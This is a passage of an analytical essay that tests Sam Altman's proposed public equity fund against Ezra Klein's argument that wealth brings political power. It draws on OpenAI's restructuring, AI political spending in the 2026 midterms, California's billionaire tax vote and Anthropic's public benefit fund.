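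The fall in work is a modest drawback. It would matter even less in the economy Altman predicts, where machines do most of the work, but more during the phase-in, while the country still depended on people's labor. The experiment can't show what would happen if every adult got the money and expected it for life, because landlords and employers don't change rents or wages for 1,000 people spread over 19 counties.

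The spending results are a bigger problem for Altman's proposal, because he wants people to own a growing piece of the economy, and these households owned about as much after receiving $36,000 over three years as they had before. They received cash, and Gale may be right that people hold on to shares for longer. But Altman's dividend would come with no rule against selling the shares, so a family behind on its rent would have good reason to sell them, probably to someone who already owned plenty.

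## Trillionaires and the power to pass the tax

Altman's Fund would put no limit on how rich anyone could become. He told Klein he would be delighted to see trillionaires, provided they paid "a lot of tax." He asked Klein to imagine a scientist who invents something that gives everyone on Earth 20 extra years of good health. The scientist charges a very high price for it, creates $100 trillion of value and becomes a trillionaire. Altman says in the New York Times transcript that he "would cheer them on."

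Klein wanted the invention too, but he couldn't picture anyone capable of it giving up because the reward was only $50 billion. He said the rest of the trillion would do more good for people who might otherwise die of malaria, and that it was "a lot of power for one person to have." Altman asked how anyone would decide how much a person may make, and Klein said they would decide through politics.

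Altman picked an easy case, a scientist who gets rich by extending everybody's life and keeps 1% of the value, or $1 trillion. Under Klein's figure the scientist would keep 0.05%, or $50 billion. Other people get at least 99% either way, so the argument is about what one person could do with the other $950 billion. Klein's answer, to have politics set the limit, works only if politics can overrule a trillionaire, and he spent much of the interview doubting that it could.

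### Klein's objection and Altman's replies

Altman forecast that AI would make the owners of companies and land much richer. Klein added that wealth brings political power, so the people who would owe Altman's taxes would also be best able to block them. "Policy reflects power," he told Altman. "It doesn't precede it." He concluded that power has to be shared out before the wealth arrives.

Klein pointed out that Jeff Bezos and Bill Gates both lived in Washington, a state with no income tax, and weren't helping to pass one. Elon Musk, he said, had just moved to Texas, at least partly to pay less tax. Altman guessed that California's unfriendliness to Musk's companies had mattered more. He also thought that most people in the technology industry were "pretty happy to pay taxes" and mainly resented being told that billionaires should not exist. Klein said he had met many venture capitalists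 who took taxes as a moral insult.

Altman answered the main objection by saying that giving people shares, unlike giving them cash, also gives them some power over time. This is partly right, because shares usually come with votes, but the shift in power would be slow. At 2.5% dilution a year, an owner who starts with 60% of the votes keeps a majority for seven years, and for longer if the owner's shares carry extra votes, as the founders' shares at Alphabet and Meta do. The public's votes would be spread across 250 million accounts. Klein made the simpler point that "you need the power to transfer first." Altman said this was deeply outside his expertise and asked what it would take. Klein didn't know and wasn't sure it could be done.

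In the essay, Altman relies on the Fund's popularity with voters and notes that Franklin Roosevelt created a safety net that had seemed impossible five years earlier. But Roosevelt did so in a depression, after owners had lost a lot of money, while Altman's tax would have to pass during a boom.

Altman also suggested setting the rules before the money is available. Klein had said much the same about setting up the politics before the technology arrives, but Altman gave an example.

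### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's profit cap limited what investors and employees could earn, with any excess going to its nonprofit. The limit started at 100 times the money invested, and Altman said it had fallen with each funding round to a single-digit multiple. He thought a company with powerful AI would reach it easily. He told Klein that OpenAI's terms were already settled. Governments could copy the idea by letting capitalism build the technology and agreeing beforehand when the public would start to own it.

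OpenAI dropped the cap in a restructuring completed in October 2025, which turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, whose owners can earn without limit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to the excess profits. In return it received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft got about 27%, and employees and other investors got the rest. The foundation still appoints the company's directors, but its percentage stake, like any other shareholder's, shrinks when OpenAI sells new shares.

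The trade leaves the nonprofit better off if AI turns out to be a decent business, but far worse off if it turns out as Altman predicted in the essay. Suppose the cap entitled investors and employees to the first $100 billion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $120 billion, the nonprofit would get $20 billion under the cap and $31 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get $900 billion under the cap and $260 billion from the stake, plus whatever the extra shares brought in.

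The cap was a weak advance rule because it was a private agreement, and OpenAI needed money from investors who preferred no limit. Klein had said in the interview that a company that must raise money has to accept the incentives that come with it. Altman wanted to write the range of the Fund's taxes into the Constitution, where no company could renegotiate it, but an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. That takes more political power than passing an ordinary tax, which makes Klein's problem harder.

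Outside enforcement made some difference at OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the nonprofit, negotiated conditions before allowing the restructuring.

### Dignity and a say in decisions

Klein thought that if he could get the politics right, he and five tax experts could work out how to distribute income, but that distributing dignity and status would be "unbelievably harder." Altman agreed completely and said dignity and status were in many ways the more important problem. He expected people to make some rare, irreversible decisions about AI, and thought steps taken now would determine who had a voice in them. He also raised an objection to his own role, asking why he should get to decide what happened with AI if he was right about it.

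Altman said a true AGI "for sure should not be in the hands of a company, certainly not ours." OpenAI had asked the public sector for funding before it created the capped-profit company, and found no interest. Klein wasn't comfortable with government control either. He didn't want China to run such a system, and wouldn't have wanted Donald Trump to run one. Altman said that the world needed something fundamentally new and that nobody had worked out what global democratic governance would look like.

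Klein still thought the money mattered most in practice, because under capitalism status follows money. Someone with a dividend but no say is better off than someone with neither.

### The first trillionaire

Musk became the world's first trillionaire on June 12, 2026, when SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns his AI business, went public. The shares opened at $150 and took his fortune to almost $1.05 trillion (South China Morning Post, *Elon Musk becomes world’s first trillionaire after SpaceX IPO*, 2026). He later fell below a trillion, climbed back above it in early October, and fell below it again three days later after losing $63 billion (Burleigh, *Elon Musk just lost his trillionaire status again after three days*, 2026). On December 3, Bloomberg's index put his fortune above $900 billion, more than the next three people on the list had combined (NEWSru.co.il, *BBI*, 2026).

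If all of Musk's wealth were in companies that paid Altman's tax, 2.5% dilution would take $22.5 billion from him in the first year, or $90 for every American adult. But if the companies grew by 7% a year, roughly the rate Altman assumes, Musk would be a trillionaire again in two and a half years, compared with a year and a half without the tax. After ten years he would have about $1.4 trillion. These figures leave aside the initial fall in share prices. Altman could accept this outcome, but the tax would do almost nothing to address Klein's worry about one person's power.

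### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The donors it names include OpenAI, Anthropic and Altman. The center campaigns for limits on political spending and argues that industries usually get the policies they pay for.

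Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races, and that most of the Republicans they backed lost. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of its biggest donors. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline."

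By October the donors were losing enthusiasm. Brockman told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The owners of AI companies also funded opposing political groups. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In a New York House primary, it spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety.

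All this counts against the simplest version of Klein's argument, that rich owners act together and get what they want. It is weaker evidence about the tax, because these groups were fighting over regulation. It also supports Klein's other claim that people who feel shut out of the gains will resist the technology. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

### California's billionaire tax

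California's vote on Proposition 40 came closer to Altman's question. The measure would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of every resident worth more than $1 billion. The health care workers' union behind it expected the tax to raise $100 billion, mostly for health care. Hwang (2026) reported in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* that billionaires spent $378 million to defeat the measure, which lost by 52.8% to 47.2%.

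The tax would have cost the billionaires about $265 for each dollar they spent opposing it. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had put in $102 million by early October and stood to owe $13 billion, according to a Fortune headline that month. If his money lowered the chance of the tax passing by one percentage point, it saved him more in expected tax than he spent. The supporters were outspent ten to one, and no individual among them had nearly as much to gain as Brin did.

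It is hard to say how much the money affected the result. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the tax from early on, as did the state's main teachers' union. Opponents argued that billionaires would leave and take their income tax with them, a serious concern in a state that depends so heavily on income tax from the rich. Still, the outcome would have changed if fewer than 3% of voters had switched sides. In June the union behind the tax had offered to cut the levy to 2%, less than Altman's tax would take every year, and Newsom's office still called it fundamentally flawed.

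Californians also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which the billionaires supported. It bans future state taxes on people's financial assets, and only another ballot measure can undo it, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Altman was right that rules can be set in advance, but in this case the owners of the assets set them before supporters of a tax did.

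Taxes on high incomes did much better. Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million. Klein had used the state as his example of the rich avoiding income tax, though Bezos had moved to Florida by the time of the vote. Colorado adopted an 8.4% rate on income over $1 million, and the legislatures of Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island approved new taxes on millionaires' incomes. So rich people can't block every tax aimed at them. But ABC News notes that spending on the Washington and Colorado measures was tiny compared with spending on California's tax on assets. Altman had also told Klein that fighting over income tax rates was "so the wrong way to be thinking about this."

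### Plans for a public stake in AI companies

OpenAI returned to the idea of shared ownership in its April 2026 policy paper. Fortune reported that the paper proposed a public wealth fund giving every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, a four-day week without a pay cut, and incentives for companies to keep and retrain workers. OpenAI presented these as ways to direct the gains of AI toward workers. Critics called the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). They had some reason to be suspicious, because a wealth fund costs OpenAI nothing until Congress creates one, and OpenAI's president was helping to pay for a campaign against strict regulation.

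Other plans differ mainly in size. Senator Bernie Sanders, who also campaigned for the California tax, has proposed a 50% levy on AI companies' stock. Altman's tax would take about 27 years to transfer that much. OpenAI has reportedly offered a 5% stake, which Altman's tax would transfer in two years. President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes. Klein's 2021 remark about not wanting Trump to run an AI system is newly relevant, because whoever runs the government would vote any shares it holds.

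At a valuation of $852 billion, 5% of OpenAI is worth $42.6 billion, or a one-time payment of about $170 for each of 250 million adults. Even half of the company would come to only about $1,700 per adult. Under the plan in Altman's essay, each would get about $13,500 every year. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Fund would tax every large company and all private land, but that is also why one AI company can't replace it.

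In October 2026, without waiting for a law, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that AI could create enormous wealth and still cause instability for many workers, so "bolder approaches may be needed." The fund might give to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, but it cannot use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. About 20% of the company's shares would go to the public good if pledges by founders and employees are counted, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

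The extra 2% most resembles Altman's plan, because the fund's share rises with the company's success. If Anthropic grew by 50% every year, the fund would gain 2% a year, close to Altman's 2.5%. At 7% growth, each extra 2% would take six years, and his tax would transfer 14% in that time. The first 5% is worth about $50 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion, which is close to the valuations Campaign Legal Center gives for Anthropic and OpenAI.

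But Anthropic wholly owns the fund. Citizens don't receive shares or votes, and nobody outside the company can require a payment. Voluntary giving avoids Klein's objection, since nobody has to outvote owners who volunteer, but the owners still decide how much to give and to whom.

None of these plans for a public stake has become law. The new laws in 2026 are the state taxes on high incomes and California's ban on taxing financial assets. The union behind Proposition 40 says it will try again in 2028, when it will also have to persuade voters to repeal the ban.
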